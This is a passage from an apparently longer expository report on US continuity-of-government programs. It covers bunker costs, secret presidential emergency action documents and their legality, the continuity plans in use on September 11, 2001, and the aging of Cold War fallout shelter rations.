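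### What the digging cost, and everything after it

The government had to excavate and equip each site, connect it to the forces and departments it was supposed to direct, pay people to keep it ready, and replace equipment as it aged. The table gives documented figures for some of these costs at several sites. The last column converts them to 2025 dollars using the consumer price index, which follows construction costs only loosely.

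| Item | What the figure covers | Original dollars | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier bunker, about 1961 | Construction | $14 million | $150 million |
| Cheyenne Mountain, about 1965 | Construction and first equipment | $142 million | $1.45 billion |
| Deep bunker under Washington, 1963 estimate | Construction, essentially | $310 million | $3.3 billion |
| National military command network, 1965–69 plan | Five years of spending on the whole network | $860 million | $8.9 billion |
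| Cheyenne Mountain computers, 1980s and 1990s | Modernization | $1.8 billion | At least $3.6 billion |
| Mount Weather, 2025 | Construction and improvements | $7.1 million | $7.1 million |

The five-year plan for the four command centers and their communications shows how much a government could spend without digging a new bunker. Even if the total that the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported included the deep bunker, the plan left about $550 million for everything else, nearly four times the cost of Cheyenne Mountain. The plan doesn't separate communications from other spending, so it gives only an upper limit on communications spending.

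The cost of permanent staff is easy to overlook because it never appears as one large sum. Staffing a single post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. That requires more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before any leave or training, and Raven Rock had five battle teams.

Running Mount Weather appears to have taken far more labor than digging it. Time describes three shifts of 40 men working around the clock for three years, or 360 worker-years. By 1991 more than 240 people worked at the finished site, so the staff did as much work every 18 months as the tunneling crews had done in total. The site already had more than 200 employees in 1965. If it averaged 200 from 1958 to 1991, they put in about 6,600 worker-years, roughly 18 times as much as the tunneling crews. Machinery and explosives would add to the cost of the digging, but probably not enough to match the cost of the staff.

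The magazine's estimate that maintaining and upgrading Mount Weather had cost "tens of millions of dollars" over 33 years probably leaves out most of the employees' pay. Even $99 million, the upper end of that range, would come to only $15,000 a year for each of the 200 employees. That is roughly a federal salary of the mid-1970s, and it would leave nothing for pumps, computers or repairs.

Modernization can also cost more than construction, as it did at Cheyenne Mountain. The table understates the difference there because it adjusts the computer spending for inflation as if the Air Force had spent it all in 1998. Much of the spending came earlier, when a dollar bought more.

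Raven Rock's equipment also changed quickly. In the 1960s the Pentagon added satellite links to the command network, which increased its communications capacity several times over.

Even modest building work adds up at a site that stays open for decades. OpenOMB's *Procurement, Construction, and Improvements, FEMA* (2025) shows that the White House budget office approved $7.092 million for construction and improvements at Mount Weather. Spending that much every year on building work alone would exceed the entire cost of the Greenbrier bunker in about 21 years, and Mount Weather has been open for 68.

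### Why the total is hard to establish

When Time described Mount Weather in December 1991, seventeen years after the airliner crash drew attention to it, FEMA's published budget still did not mention the site. David Cole, who handled the agency's relations with Congress, said that he knew little about it and that much of it was in the "black", or secret, program. People inside the agency called it the Special Facility, and Becton worked there for almost two years before he heard the name Mount Weather.

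So many organizations paid for continuity of government that there would have been no single bill even without the secrecy. The Army managed Raven Rock. A Navy unit maintained an underground command post at Camp David and a refitted torpedo boat on the Potomac for the president's escape. From the mid-1950s until 1970, the Air Force kept a helicopter squadron ready to evacuate him from Washington. Its crews posed as an ordinary rescue unit and carried torches and crowbars in case they had to cut into the shelter under the White House. The Federal Reserve had a 140,000-square-foot shelter at Culpeper, Virginia, where it stored a nine-foot-high wall of banknotes to restart the economy.

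Smaller costs were spread across the budgets of ordinary departments. Martha Girard, who directed the government's official daily journal, the *Federal Register*, was to publish an emergency edition from Mount Weather. In exercises during the 1980s, she spent days there practicing on an aging manual typewriter. Her agency paid her salary from its normal budget, and the other officials who took part were presumably paid the same way.

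In *Civil Defense*, Elmer Staats (1977), the federal government's chief auditor, found that the agencies in charge did not always know one another's plans. Under the system he described, each essential agency named three teams, one to stay at headquarters and two to move elsewhere. The regions had a similar arrangement, with teams that would move to protected federal centers. One agency in the Defense Department housed its staff in these centers in peacetime, and another, in the General Services Administration, coordinated the continuity plans.

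The center at Maynard, Massachusetts, was a two-story underground building for about 320 people, with its own wells and generators. The one at Santa Rosa, California, was a small earth-covered hut that could hold 56 of the roughly 317 officials who would need it. The Defense agency was considering two replacement sites there, but officials at the coordinating agency knew little about the first and had never heard of the second. Only 4 of the 27 agencies with emergency duties in that region had current plans. If officials could not say who would go to a shelter, or which shelter the government intended to build, they could hardly have calculated the cost of the whole program.

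The arrangement changed little after the Cold War. In *Executive Branch Continuity of Operations (COOP)*, an overview for Congress, Petersen (2005) calls the planning "highly decentralized", with each agency writing plans for its own operations and keeping the full versions from the public. In a companion report, *Continuity of Operations (COOP) in the Executive Branch* (2005), Petersen says that FEMA told agencies to budget for their own programs but appeared to have no power to make them do so. The presidential directive behind the system, issued in 1998, was classified.

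Any total would also depend on how an accountant divided shared costs. Raven Rock's messages traveled over the Defense Department's general communications system, which the military would have needed anyway. Mount Weather's staff monitored floods and earthquakes and tested radiation instruments for peacetime emergencies. Only part of the cost of these circuits and staff belongs to continuity of government, because the shelters needed them but they also served other purposes.

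Federal accounts now include a line for Mount Weather, but it covers construction and improvements, not staff salaries. In May 2025, $7.092 million was approved under that line, and in February 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved $3.7 million. The two figures can't simply be added together, because both come from one fund that FEMA can draw on from 2025 to 2027, and the second may include money left over from the first.

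## Secret emergency orders prepared for the president

A president who reached a shelter or a command aircraft would still have needed orders that officials and citizens had reason to obey. Since the Eisenhower administration, the White House has kept such orders, known as presidential emergency action documents (PEADs), drafted and ready to sign. The government classifies them as secret, and according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that campaigns for more oversight of them, nobody has ever declassified or leaked one. The public knows about them only from other records that mention them.

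### Drafting orders before the attack

The documents take three forms. An executive order directs federal agencies. A proclamation formally declares a condition such as a state of emergency, and can activate dormant legal powers. A message to Congress asks lawmakers to act, and may include a joint resolution for them to pass.

Archivists removed the drafts of the orders from the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Binder* (2022), a declassified White House folder, but left lists of what they took out. A typical draft consisted of a summary, the order and comments. None of the orders that the archivists counted separately was longer than four pages, though the comments on one two-page order filled nine.

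Many agencies have helped draft the orders. In the late 1970s, the White House budget office led a legal update. Under George W. Bush, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, revised at least one document. The FBI released 16 pages of its own file, *Presidential Emergency Action Documents, Pre-Positioning Program* (2016), and withheld 189, many of which it referred to FEMA or the Justice Department.

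The Black Vault's *Federal Emergency Plan D / Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs)* describes Plan D-Minus, a 1950s plan that assumed several hundred nuclear warheads had killed 48 million Americans at once and destroyed the White House and the Pentagon. It also assumed that the relocation sites barely worked and the financial system had collapsed. Under the plan, the president would immediately sign the prepared orders, and new emergency departments would draw staff from a reserve of 1,700 people with management training.

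Nobody could expect lawyers to draft orders in those conditions, or Congress to debate them. Without orders, an official who needed to requisition fuel could not have shown that he was entitled to it. *The Presidential “Football” From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (National Security Archive, 2023) quotes an official description of the prepared documents, which were meant "to clothe the President with formal emergency powers". During the Cold War, military aides carried them in the Football, the case that stays near the president so that he can order the use of nuclear weapons. In a May 1979 memo to President Carter's national security adviser, *Meeting with the Vice President and Hugh Carter on the PEADs*, Odom explained that signing the documents would also start mobilization for war and the emergency allocation of economic resources.

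### What the early documents covered

The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) cites official reports from the 1960s describing documents that authorized the president to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court decide whether his detention is lawful. Other documents let him detain "dangerous persons" inside the United States, censor the news media and prevent international travel. Under Plan D-Minus, the people to be detained were those on the Security Index, an FBI list.

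Early Cold War records also mention several forms of martial law and a general warrant to search and seize people and property. Another document would have established military areas like those the government used in the Second World War to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. One would have declared a state of war, and another would have suspended the *Federal Register*, despite the plan for an emergency edition from Mount Weather.

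These descriptions come from officials who discussed the documents, so we know what subjects the orders covered but not how they were worded. We don't know, for example, how long a detention could last or what had to happen before the president could sign an order.

### A planner objects to legal limits

The Carter administration found the documents "badly out of date" and began to revise them. Officials described some as of "doubtful legality" or "even illegal". In the Office of the Vice President's memo *PEADs* (1978), Denis Clift, Vice President Mondale's national security aide, compared the new draft with a version from 1970. He noted that the reviewers had recommended deleting two documents: number 10, which dealt with censorship, and number 100A, which was held in reserve and would have temporarily suspended habeas corpus.

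Clift thought the revision followed peacetime law too closely. The new draft required the Senate to confirm the director of the Office of Defense Resources, who would be one of the most important officials in governing the country. Clift doubted that the Senate could do this soon enough after a nuclear attack. The draft also required the secretary of state to follow treaties and international law when restraining foreign diplomats, and it no longer mentioned "protective custody". Clift wrote that by trying to include Congress and respect citizens' ordinary rights, the reviewers risked "unnecessarily constraining the effectiveness" of whoever had to govern.

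Clift also worried that an enemy might find out where Congress would convene, since the draft specified the location. He asked whether the orders would go out by telex, with a broadcast by the president or his successor, and whether Congress had the equipment to send its joint resolution to anyone. If nobody outside could receive a signed order, it would have been as useless as the deep bunker under Washington.

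Odom was dissatisfied for a different reason. He thought the mobilization system in the documents was inadequate for nuclear war and could not be adapted to the Pentagon's plans for lesser contingencies. His main example was the reinforcement of NATO, not unrest at home. Still, the memo shows that by 1979 at least one White House official wanted emergency powers usable in emergencies smaller than nuclear war. The Brennan Center reports that later administrations extended the documents to other emergencies that disrupt the normal operation of government.

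### The records from the Bush library

In 2018 the Brennan Center requested records about the documents from the George W. Bush Presidential Library. In 2022 the library released more than 500 pages, after removing almost everything of substance from them, and withheld about 6,000 others as classified.

The pages come from reviews in 2004, 2006 and 2008. One official called the work an "urgent and compelling security effort" given the threats that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The library's lists also include a February 19, 2002 memo titled "Final PEAD Review & Update", so an earlier review had apparently ended within about five months of the attacks.

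By 2008 officials had increased the number of documents from 48 to 56, and the Brennan Center found no sign that they had withdrawn any. The total was still 56 in 2017, according to a Justice Department budget request cited in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2024), Senate testimony by the co-director of the center's national security program. The request also disclosed that the Trump administration was reviewing the documents.

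The evidence about their contents is fragmentary:

| Subject | What the released pages contain | What the Brennan Center infers |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | References to at least one document that would carry out a wartime power over wire communications | Officials added three more, and a president might apply the power to the internet |
| Detention | A June 2008 note that Justice Department lawyers were still revising a document because of a recent Supreme Court opinion | The document concerns habeas corpus and descends from the early Cold War version |
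| Foreign travel | References to a 1978 law that allows passport restrictions in war or when travelers face imminent danger | Restricting passports was still an option in 2008 |
| Other powers | A citation of the national emergency proclaimed after September 11 | Some documents would trigger further powers that depend on such a proclamation |

The evidence on communications is the most solid. A law from the Second World War, now section 706 of the Communications Act, lets the president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. In the 1940s the law covered telephones and telegrams. A Bush official wrote by hand that it was "very broad", and according to another note, it extended beyond the common carriers that the Federal Communications Commission regulates. The Brennan Center warns that a president could treat it as a "kill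 switch" for much of the internet. The notes show that officials were interested in how far the power reached, but not that anyone planned to shut down the internet.

The inference about habeas corpus is weaker. The timing fits *Boumediene v. Bush*, the June 2008 ruling that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention in court. But those prisoners were foreigners, so the ruling might also have required changes to a document about detaining enemy aliens. The Brennan Center concludes that the early documents suspending habeas corpus had survived in some form, but according to Clift's memo, reviewers had recommended deleting such a document thirty years earlier. Either the Carter administration kept it anyway, a later administration restored it, or the 2008 document was about something else.

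The reporter William Arkin noticed that few, if any, of the released pages concerned the military. He suspects that officials discussed the military's role at a higher level of classification. If he is right, the boldest claims of presidential power may be missing from the release.

### Whether the orders would be lawful

The dispute is over what the orders might contain and who should check them, not whether to prepare for emergencies. *What Are PEADs and Why They Aren’t Scary*, a short defense published by the Mississippi Law Journal, calls the documents "just good planning", and Goitein agrees that drafting orders before a foreseeable crisis is prudent.

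Some of the known documents are easy to defend. A president who asks Congress for a resolution claims no new power. An order under section 706 uses a power that Congress granted, although applying it to the internet would stretch the statute's wording. Goitein counts more than 130 legal powers that a president gains by declaring a national emergency, and with a prepared order the president could quickly invoke any of them.

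Other documents would need authority that the president probably lacks. The Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus only in cases of rebellion or invasion, and mentions this among the powers of Congress. The Fourth Amendment was written to forbid general warrants. Presidents have sometimes claimed an inherent power to do whatever an emergency requires, but the Supreme Court rejected a version of that claim in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Fisher (2024), in *Presidential Power in National Security*, calls the claim "illusory".

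The planners' best reply is that Congress might be unable to act. In 1861 President Lincoln suspended habeas corpus on his own authority while Congress was out of session, and Congress didn't authorize suspension until 1863. After an attack like the one in Plan D-Minus, there might be no functioning Congress for months. But this argument applies only until lawmakers can meet. It justifies an order that expires unless Congress approves it, but not using the same order in a crisis when Congress can still meet.

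### The warnings of 2026

Critics fear that kind of use. In April 2026, Winer (2026), a former State Department official, described in *Emergency Planning* how President Trump might use the documents if his party lost control of Congress in the November elections. In this scenario, Trump would dispute the results, treat the protests that followed as a national emergency and sign orders to detain people, seize property and restrict communications.

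Winer's account was a scenario, and he offered no evidence that any current document covers elections or protests. Many of the steps he described, such as conspiracy charges and tax investigations, would rely on ordinary law. He also wrote that no president had ever used the documents, but this would be hard for an outsider to confirm because a president could sign a prepared order and publish it under an ordinary title.

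Winer's argument about timing is stronger. In Raw Story's *Insider warns of secret Trump plot*, published in May, he pointed out that courts could test the documents only after a president had used them. Even when judges hurry, a ruling can take weeks. In the steel case, Truman ordered the seizure on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, on June 2. Eight weeks of detention would be harder for a person to recover from than eight weeks of government control would be for a steel company.

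Existing law would give that person a strong case. In 1971 Congress repealed the act that had allowed preventive detention. It also prohibited the government from detaining citizens unless an act of Congress authorizes it. The repeal's House sponsor suggested in debate that the ban would not apply under martial law in a true emergency, but the statute contains no such exception. Morales-Doyle (2026), in *Trump Can’t Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections*, argues that the president has no power to declare martial law.

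### Showing the documents to Congress

The executive branch must report even its most sensitive covert operations to at least some members of Congress, but no law requires it to disclose these documents. Goitein found no evidence that the relevant committees had ever seen them. In 2020 Senator Ed Markey introduced the REIGN Act, which would require the president to give them to those committees. Other lawmakers later put versions of it into two larger bills, the Protecting Our Democracy Act and the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act. Neither Markey's bill nor the Protecting Our Democracy Act would make anything public. The National Security Reforms and Accountability Act would require officials to consider declassifying the documents but leave the decision to them.

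Goitein also wants Congress to see the legal opinions behind the documents. If government lawyers have read too much into a statute, lawmakers could then correct it before an emergency.

Planners have reasons to involve few people. Clift warned in 1978 that seeking agreement among too many officials would dilute the documents, and an enemy could exploit details such as a meeting place. These are good arguments against publishing the documents but weak ones against briefing a few members of Congress, whose leaders kept the Greenbrier secret for three decades.

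In November 2026, after the elections, *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urged Congress to start limiting the president's emergency powers. Markey's proposal would be only a small step in that direction, because the president could keep all the documents and rewrite them at will, as long as the committees received copies.

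## September 11, 2001: the continuity plans in use

On September 11, 2001, the White House used its continuity plans in a real attack for the first time. Officials had drawn them up for a Soviet nuclear strike, but the attackers were nineteen al Qaeda hijackers aboard four airliners. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, produced the fullest account of the day. According to its *Notes*, investigators examined the continuity plans only as far as they needed to follow what senior officials did and said. The Commission therefore traced the president, vice president and defense secretary closely, but not the hundreds of officials who left Washington for the bunkers.

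### From the first crash to the president's return

The times up to 10:30 come from the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, and the later ones come from its *Wartime*. All are Eastern.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 a.m. | An airliner hits the World Trade Center's North Tower |
| 9:03 | A second airliner hits the South Tower |
| 9:05 | President George W. Bush hears of it in a Florida classroom |
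| 9:37 | A third airliner hits the Pentagon as Vice President Dick Cheney enters the tunnel to the White House shelter |
| About 9:54 | Air Force One takes off with no fixed destination |
| About 9:58 | Cheney reaches the shelter's conference room |
| About 9:59 | The White House asks the Pentagon for continuity of government measures |
| 10:03 | The fourth airliner crashes in Pennsylvania |
| Just before 10:30 | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reaches the Pentagon's command center |
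| About 11:45 | Air Force One lands at Barksdale Air Force Base, Louisiana |
| 2:50 p.m. | Air Force One lands at Offutt Air Force Base, Nebraska |
| About 3:15 | Bush meets his advisers by secure video |
| 8:30 | Bush addresses the nation from the White House |

The Secret Service could have moved Cheney sooner. Soon after the second crash, one of its senior agents learned from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that more aircraft were missing, but the news never reached Cheney's guards. At 9:33 the control tower at Reagan National Airport warned that an aircraft was heading for the White House. The officer who took the call was about to raise the alarm when the tower told him the aircraft was turning away. It then circled back, and just before 9:36 agents rushed Cheney out of his chair, getting him into the tunnel about a minute later. The shelter was close enough to reach quickly,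 but agents did not start moving him until 33 minutes after the second crash. If the hijackers had kept flying toward the White House, Cheney would probably still have been in his office when they reached it.

Bush meant to return to Washington, but at the airport his chief of staff and the Secret Service argued against it, as did Cheney by telephone. The pilot took off to get the president into the air, and turned west at about 10:10. At Barksdale Air Force Base, the room proposed for Bush's statement had no telephones or electrical outlets, so his staff had to find another. The Secret Service then chose Offutt because it had command facilities and beds for 50 people, and he could stay there for several days if necessary. He left for Washington the same afternoon, over his aides' objections. His decision was consistent with the conclusion officials had reached in 1962 that a president would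 not leave the capital in a crisis.

Rumsfeld was in his office when the airliner hit the Pentagon, and he went out to the parking lot to help with the rescue. He didn't reach the command center for most of an hour. He stayed in the building that day, while his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, went to Raven Rock. General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded NORAD, was still making the half-hour drive from his headquarters to the operations center in Cheyenne Mountain when the order to shoot down hijacked aircraft went out.

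Congress no longer had the Greenbrier bunker, which had closed six years earlier. Police cleared the Capitol, and most members scattered around the city. Congressional leaders later said that helicopters took several of them to a protected site outside Washington, which other accounts identify as Mount Weather. The group included House Speaker Dennis Hastert, who was next in line to the presidency after Cheney. They returned to the Capitol that evening.

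### An order that did not reach the pilots

Officials had trouble talking to one another even though the attack had destroyed none of the main command centers. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each opened a separate conference call. Before 10:00, none of the three included the right people from both the FAA and the military. NORAD asked three times whether the FAA was on the Pentagon's call. An FAA representative joined at 10:17, but he had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to senior officials. Bush could not reach Rumsfeld for a time, and his line to the White House shelter kept cutting off.

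The order to shoot down hijacked aircraft was the hardest test of these links. Such an order normally passes from the president to the defense secretary and then to the military commander. Between about 10:10 and 10:18, Cheney twice authorized fighters to attack an aircraft that he believed was approaching Washington, but that had crashed at 10:03. He told the 9/11 Commission that Bush had already agreed to this by telephone. Bush also remembered the call, but the Commission found no record of it in the surviving documents, which were incomplete. Joshua Bolten, an aide in the shelter, suggested that Cheney call Bush to confirm the order, and Cheney did so at 10:18.

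NORAD's northeastern center received the shootdown order at 10:31. Its officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it and didn't pass it on, so its pilots still had instructions only to identify aircraft. Meanwhile, the Secret Service had gone outside the chain of command and asked an Air National Guard unit at Andrews Air Force Base for fighters. Those pilots, who began taking off at 10:38, had permission to decide for themselves when to fire. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about them. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had their orders and that he understood they had already brought down "a couple of aircraft", but they hadn't shot down any.

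False reports made decisions harder. At about 10:30 people in the shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again ordered an attack, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter. Around the same time, officials warned Bush of a threat against Air Force One. The Secret Service later traced the warning to a misunderstanding by a watch officer in the White House. In the 1960s the Joint Chiefs had worried that a president in a deep bunker might survive but be unable to give an order. On September 11 the president and vice president survived and the equipment mostly worked, but the attack order did not reach most of the pilots over Washington.

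The line of succession faced an easier test, because nobody had to take over from a dead or missing president or prove to a doubtful officer that he was now in charge. By late morning the president, vice president and speaker were in three different places, so a single attack could not have killed them all.

### Stuck in traffic

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser who ran its video conference that morning, later told ABC News' *'Shadow Government' Readies for Next 9/11* (2003) that "the continuity of government plans were inadequate". Headquarters staff assigned to the alternate sites got caught in traffic as they tried to leave the city, and many took a long time to arrive.

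Clarke was well placed to know, but he gave no arrival times, so it is unclear whether the typical delay was one hour or several. His account fits the timetable, since the White House asked for continuity measures almost an hour after the second crash, when other office workers were already heading home. In a missile attack, anyone still in traffic after half an hour would have been too late.

### Ninety days underground

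The deployment continued long after Bush returned. By late October or early November, senior civil servants from every cabinet department had begun working in shifts at two fortified sites outside Washington. The Washington Post disclosed the arrangement on March 1, 2002, and Bush confirmed the general policy the same day. CBS News' *The Shadow Government* reports that most of the first group went home after about 90 days. They lived and worked underground around the clock and could not bring their families or tell anyone where they were going. If Washington were destroyed, they were to limit disruption to food, water, power, transport and public order, and later rebuild the government. Several departments, including Justice and the Treasury, had prepared to transfer legal powers to officials who would not normally hold them.

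The Post put the number at about 100, according to the Center for Public Integrity. An Associated Press report in the Southeast Missourian gives a range of 70 to 150, depending on how serious the threat seemed. White House staff served much shorter turns of three or four days.

The sites were dated. *Gov't Seeks Safety in Secret Locations* (Woodward, 2002) cites a person who had often delivered supplies to one of them and who described battleship-gray desks, 1950s decor and poor air. New furniture was on its way. The government refused to name the sites, but their neighbors had known about them for years. A woman whose yard bordered one said that half the country knew. Bush's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, defended the secrecy by pointing to the Greenbrier, which had become a tourist attraction after too many people talked about it.

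According to the Federation of American Scientists (2002), U.S. News & World Report and the Cleveland Plain Dealer both reported in October 2001 that officials had activated the plans, but few people noticed. Democracy Now! reports that the Senate majority leader, Tom Daschle, and Robert Byrd, the senator third in line to the presidency, said nobody had informed them. The White House replied that it had briefed two Senate officials on September 22 and that Byrd had declined a similar briefing. The two officials said their briefing had not covered the executive branch's plans.

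### A short attack on a working country

The attack ended about four minutes after the White House asked for continuity measures. Nobody in the shelter knew this, so for the next half hour officials acted as if more aircraft were coming. Their decisions are good evidence of how leaders behave when they believe an attack is continuing. But no enemy cut their telephone lines, followed Air Force One to Barksdale or struck the sites where staff were gathering. The hijackers had died in the crashes, and al Qaeda had no means of attacking the mountain bunkers in Pennsylvania and Virginia.

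The bunkers also had a functioning country around them. Civil aviation began to resume on September 13 and the stock markets reopened on September 17. Trucks could bring food, fuel and furniture to the underground offices, and officials could go home when their replacements arrived. The 90-day rotation was longer than the month or so that most Cold War bunkers could operate sealed, but it was little test of whether those bunkers would have lasted a month on their own air, water and power. It did show that a government can keep about a hundred managers underground for months if it can resupply and replace them.

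### Planning for no warning

The first changes addressed the failures Clarke had described. By September 2003 the White House had upgraded old computers and communications equipment in the bunkers and reduced the number of people deployed there. It had also stopped relying on staff being able to escape Washington. Clarke said employees in Los Angeles and Chicago had trained to take over if the capital disappeared without warning. Planners call this devolution, the transfer of duties to people who are already elsewhere.

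National policy changed more slowly. In May 2007 Bush ordered agencies to be able to perform their most important functions at alternate sites within 12 hours of activation, and to continue for up to 30 days. This still assumed that people could travel. President Obama replaced that policy in 2016, and *Executive Order 13961* (2020) built on his version with a program called Federal Mission Resilience. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2023) told departments to stop counting on enough warning to relocate, and instead to routinely spread their leaders, staff, equipment and data among several places so that losing one would interrupt little. Departments could still move people if there was time.

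A second directive, FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), requires plans that work with little or no notice. An agency can protect a function by distributing it, devolving it, relocating it or hardening its site. Distribution solves the traffic problem and forces an attacker to hit several cities instead of one. But scattered officials depend even more on communications than officials in a single bunker do, and communications were a serious weakness on September 11.

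President Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy on January 19, 2025, his last full day in office, and the White House revoked most of the 2020 order the same day. Two months later, President Trump ordered a review of all continuity policies within 180 days (White House, *Executive Order 14239*, 2025). The administration does not appear to have published a replacement.

The same order called for a broader resilience strategy within 90 days, but the White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) about a year late. The strategy keeps the idea of distribution by calling for command and coordination to be spread across the country's regions. But it rejects planning for all hazards alike, which FEMA's 2023 directive had endorsed, and favors "realistic assessments" over "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This principle is awkward for continuity planning because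 few people would have considered the September 11 attacks realistic the day before.

The government also remains interested in bunkers. The shelter Cheney used was under the East Wing of the White House, which Trump demolished in 2025 to make room for a ballroom. *What We Know About the ‘Massive’ Military Complex Being Built* (Lee, 2026) describes plans to rebuild an underground bunker there. Trump has cited security as a reason for the $600 million ballroom project. Former officials object that the White House already has a newer fortified shelter, according to *Trump's big ballroom claim blown apart by insiders* (Raw Story, 2026).

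A summary of press reports, Ranked News' *White House secret bunker undermines Trump’s security case for $600m ballroom* (2026), describes the White House shelter as 60 feet below street level, with its own air system and a month's food. The government commissioned it after September 11 and finished it under Obama. At that depth it could not survive a direct nuclear hit, although the summary calls it nuclear-proof. Its main advantage is a private elevator that would let a president reach it within minutes.

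## The American public fallout shelters and the decay of their supplies

In a nuclear attack, the federal government expected most Americans to go to the nearest solid building, such as an office block, a school or a library, and stay in its basement or inner rooms until the fallout outside became less radioactive. From 1961 it surveyed buildings across the country, put signs on the suitable ones and supplied them with food, water containers, medical and sanitation kits and radiation meters. By 1970 it had stocked places for about 103 million people, half the population. Officials wanted the food to keep for at least five years. Much of it stayed in place far longer, because nobody had both the duty and the money to replace it.

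### Shelter space in existing buildings

President Kennedy's program involved almost no construction. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Pentagon ran a four-week course for about 120 instructors at an Army school in Virginia. These instructors would train 1,000 supervisors from architecture and engineering firms, who would train perhaps 10,000 field engineers. The first year's budget was $207.6 million, including $93 million for surveying and marking buildings and $58.8 million for supplies. Officials expected to find 50 million shelter spaces by December 1962.

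They eventually found nearly four times as many. GAO's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971) gives the totals for June 1970:

| Stage | Spaces | Share of those identified |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | 194.8 million | 100% |
| Licensed by the building's owner | 127.8 million | 66% |
| Marked with signs | 107.5 million | 55% |
| Stocked | 103.4 million | 53% |

Each shelter space was 10 square feet in a building with room for at least 50 people. It also needed a protection factor of at least 40, so someone inside would receive no more than a fortieth of the radiation outdoors. If two weeks outdoors would expose a person to 3,440 roentgens, two weeks in such a space would expose them to at most 86, enough to cause nausea but rarely death. The required protection factor had been 5,000 in the mid-1950s. Officials lowered it in steps because they had little money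 and research suggested that weaker shelters would save nearly as many lives.

Owners received no payment for licensing their buildings. Staats found that some refused, mainly because they wanted the space for storage.

The surveyors could only find space in existing buildings, so most of the fallout shelter spaces were in downtown business districts, which a Soviet attack was likely to destroy. Major cities had 2.5 spaces per person, and the rest of the country had fewer than 0.4. The spaces stocked with supplies could hold 58 percent of the people in major cities and 14 percent of those elsewhere.

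The Office of Civil Defense, which ran the program, wanted to pay builders about $10 for each shelter space they added in areas that lacked them, but Congress refused the money. It had already cut Kennedy's civil defense request for fiscal 1963 from $756.9 million to $128 million. From 1962 to 1970 civil defense received about $1 billion in all, and its share of the defense budget fell from 0.55 percent to 0.1 percent.

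### The ration

Defense Secretary McNamara first planned to store five days' food and two weeks' water. The program settled on about 700 calories a day for two weeks, the time usually allowed for fallout to weaken, and researchers tested similar diets on volunteers. The food was crackers, biscuits or wafers of bulgur (parboiled wheat), supplemented with lemon and cherry hard candy. The City of St. Paul's emergency plan (1962) lists 3½ gallons of water for each shelter space, or a quart a day for 14 days. *At Cold War Nuclear Fallout Shelters, These Foods Were Stocked for Survival* (Pruitt, 2020) reports that Nabisco, Kroger and other companies made more than 20 billion crackers before production ended in 1964.

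Staats put the supplies at about 165,000 tons, worth $122 million. That comes to only 3.2 pounds and $1.18 for each stocked space. Two weeks at 700 calories a day would take nearly 5 pounds of crackers, so the average space had at most about two-thirds of the intended food. The Office of Civil Defense acknowledged in 1971 that many of its stocked shelters were not filled to capacity. Some of the food may never have reached a shelter. According to the Kansas Museum of History, officials belatedly rushed out food kits around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, and many rotted in warehouses.

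### How the food and the cans aged

In 1962 Paul Visher, a Pentagon civil defense official, told Congress that bulgur was known to keep well because it had stayed edible for 3,000 years in an Egyptian pyramid. *Foods for Fallout Shelters. II. Food Storage, Packaging, and Surveillance*, a journal article by food scientists from the same year, was more cautious. It estimated that unprocessed grain would last 20 to 50 years if it stayed dry and free of insects, but warned that milled grain oxidizes more easily and that tin cans might not last in a damp shelter. It recommended regular inspections so that officials could replace food before it became unacceptable.

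The government had bought the rations with "little or no information" about how long they would keep, according to *Storage Stability of Civil Defense Shelter Rations* (Cecil and Woodroof, 1967). To find out, the Army hired the University of Georgia in June 1962. Researchers stored ten batches of crackers, biscuits and wafers, and later three of candy, at temperatures from 0 to 100°F. At intervals they opened samples, tested the cans for leaks, measured chemical signs of rancidity and had the food tasted and scored.

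Food turns rancid when oxygen reacts with its fat. *Bulgur Wafers and Adjuncts for Fallout Shelter Rations*, a government laboratory study, reports that linoleic acid makes up more than half of the fatty acids in wheat. This acid loses a hydrogen atom easily, and oxygen then bonds to it, forming a peroxide. Peroxides break down into smaller molecules that smell and taste stale. The reaction also produces fragments that react with more fat, so it speeds up once started, and heat speeds it up further. In a whole grain, most of the fat is enclosed in the germ, but milling exposes it to the air.

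A sealed can limits the damage because it contains little oxygen. Air is about 21 percent oxygen, but Cecil (1968) found in *Storage Stability of Civil Defense Shelter Rations* that after five years the average was 17.6 percent in sound cans kept at 0°F, 13 percent at 40°F and 4 percent or less at 100°F. The missing oxygen had presumably reacted with the food or the metal. Packing the wafers in nitrogen would have removed most of the oxygen at the start, and early taste tests suggested that this would help.

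A leak lets in more oxygen and moisture. To find leaks, the researchers held each can in warm water for two minutes and watched for bubbles. Over the whole study, about 11 percent of the cans leaked and another 6 percent were suspect. In the 1968 round, the figures were 16 and 22 percent. Batches varied greatly. Every can of one type of biscuit leaked, while one batch of candy had had no leaks since its 18-month examination. Nearly all the fiberboard cases in the hot rooms fell below the specified strength. Some real shelters had stacks twice as high as the laboratory's, so the study could not show whether the bottom cases in those shelters would collapse.

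### Supplies that nobody replaced

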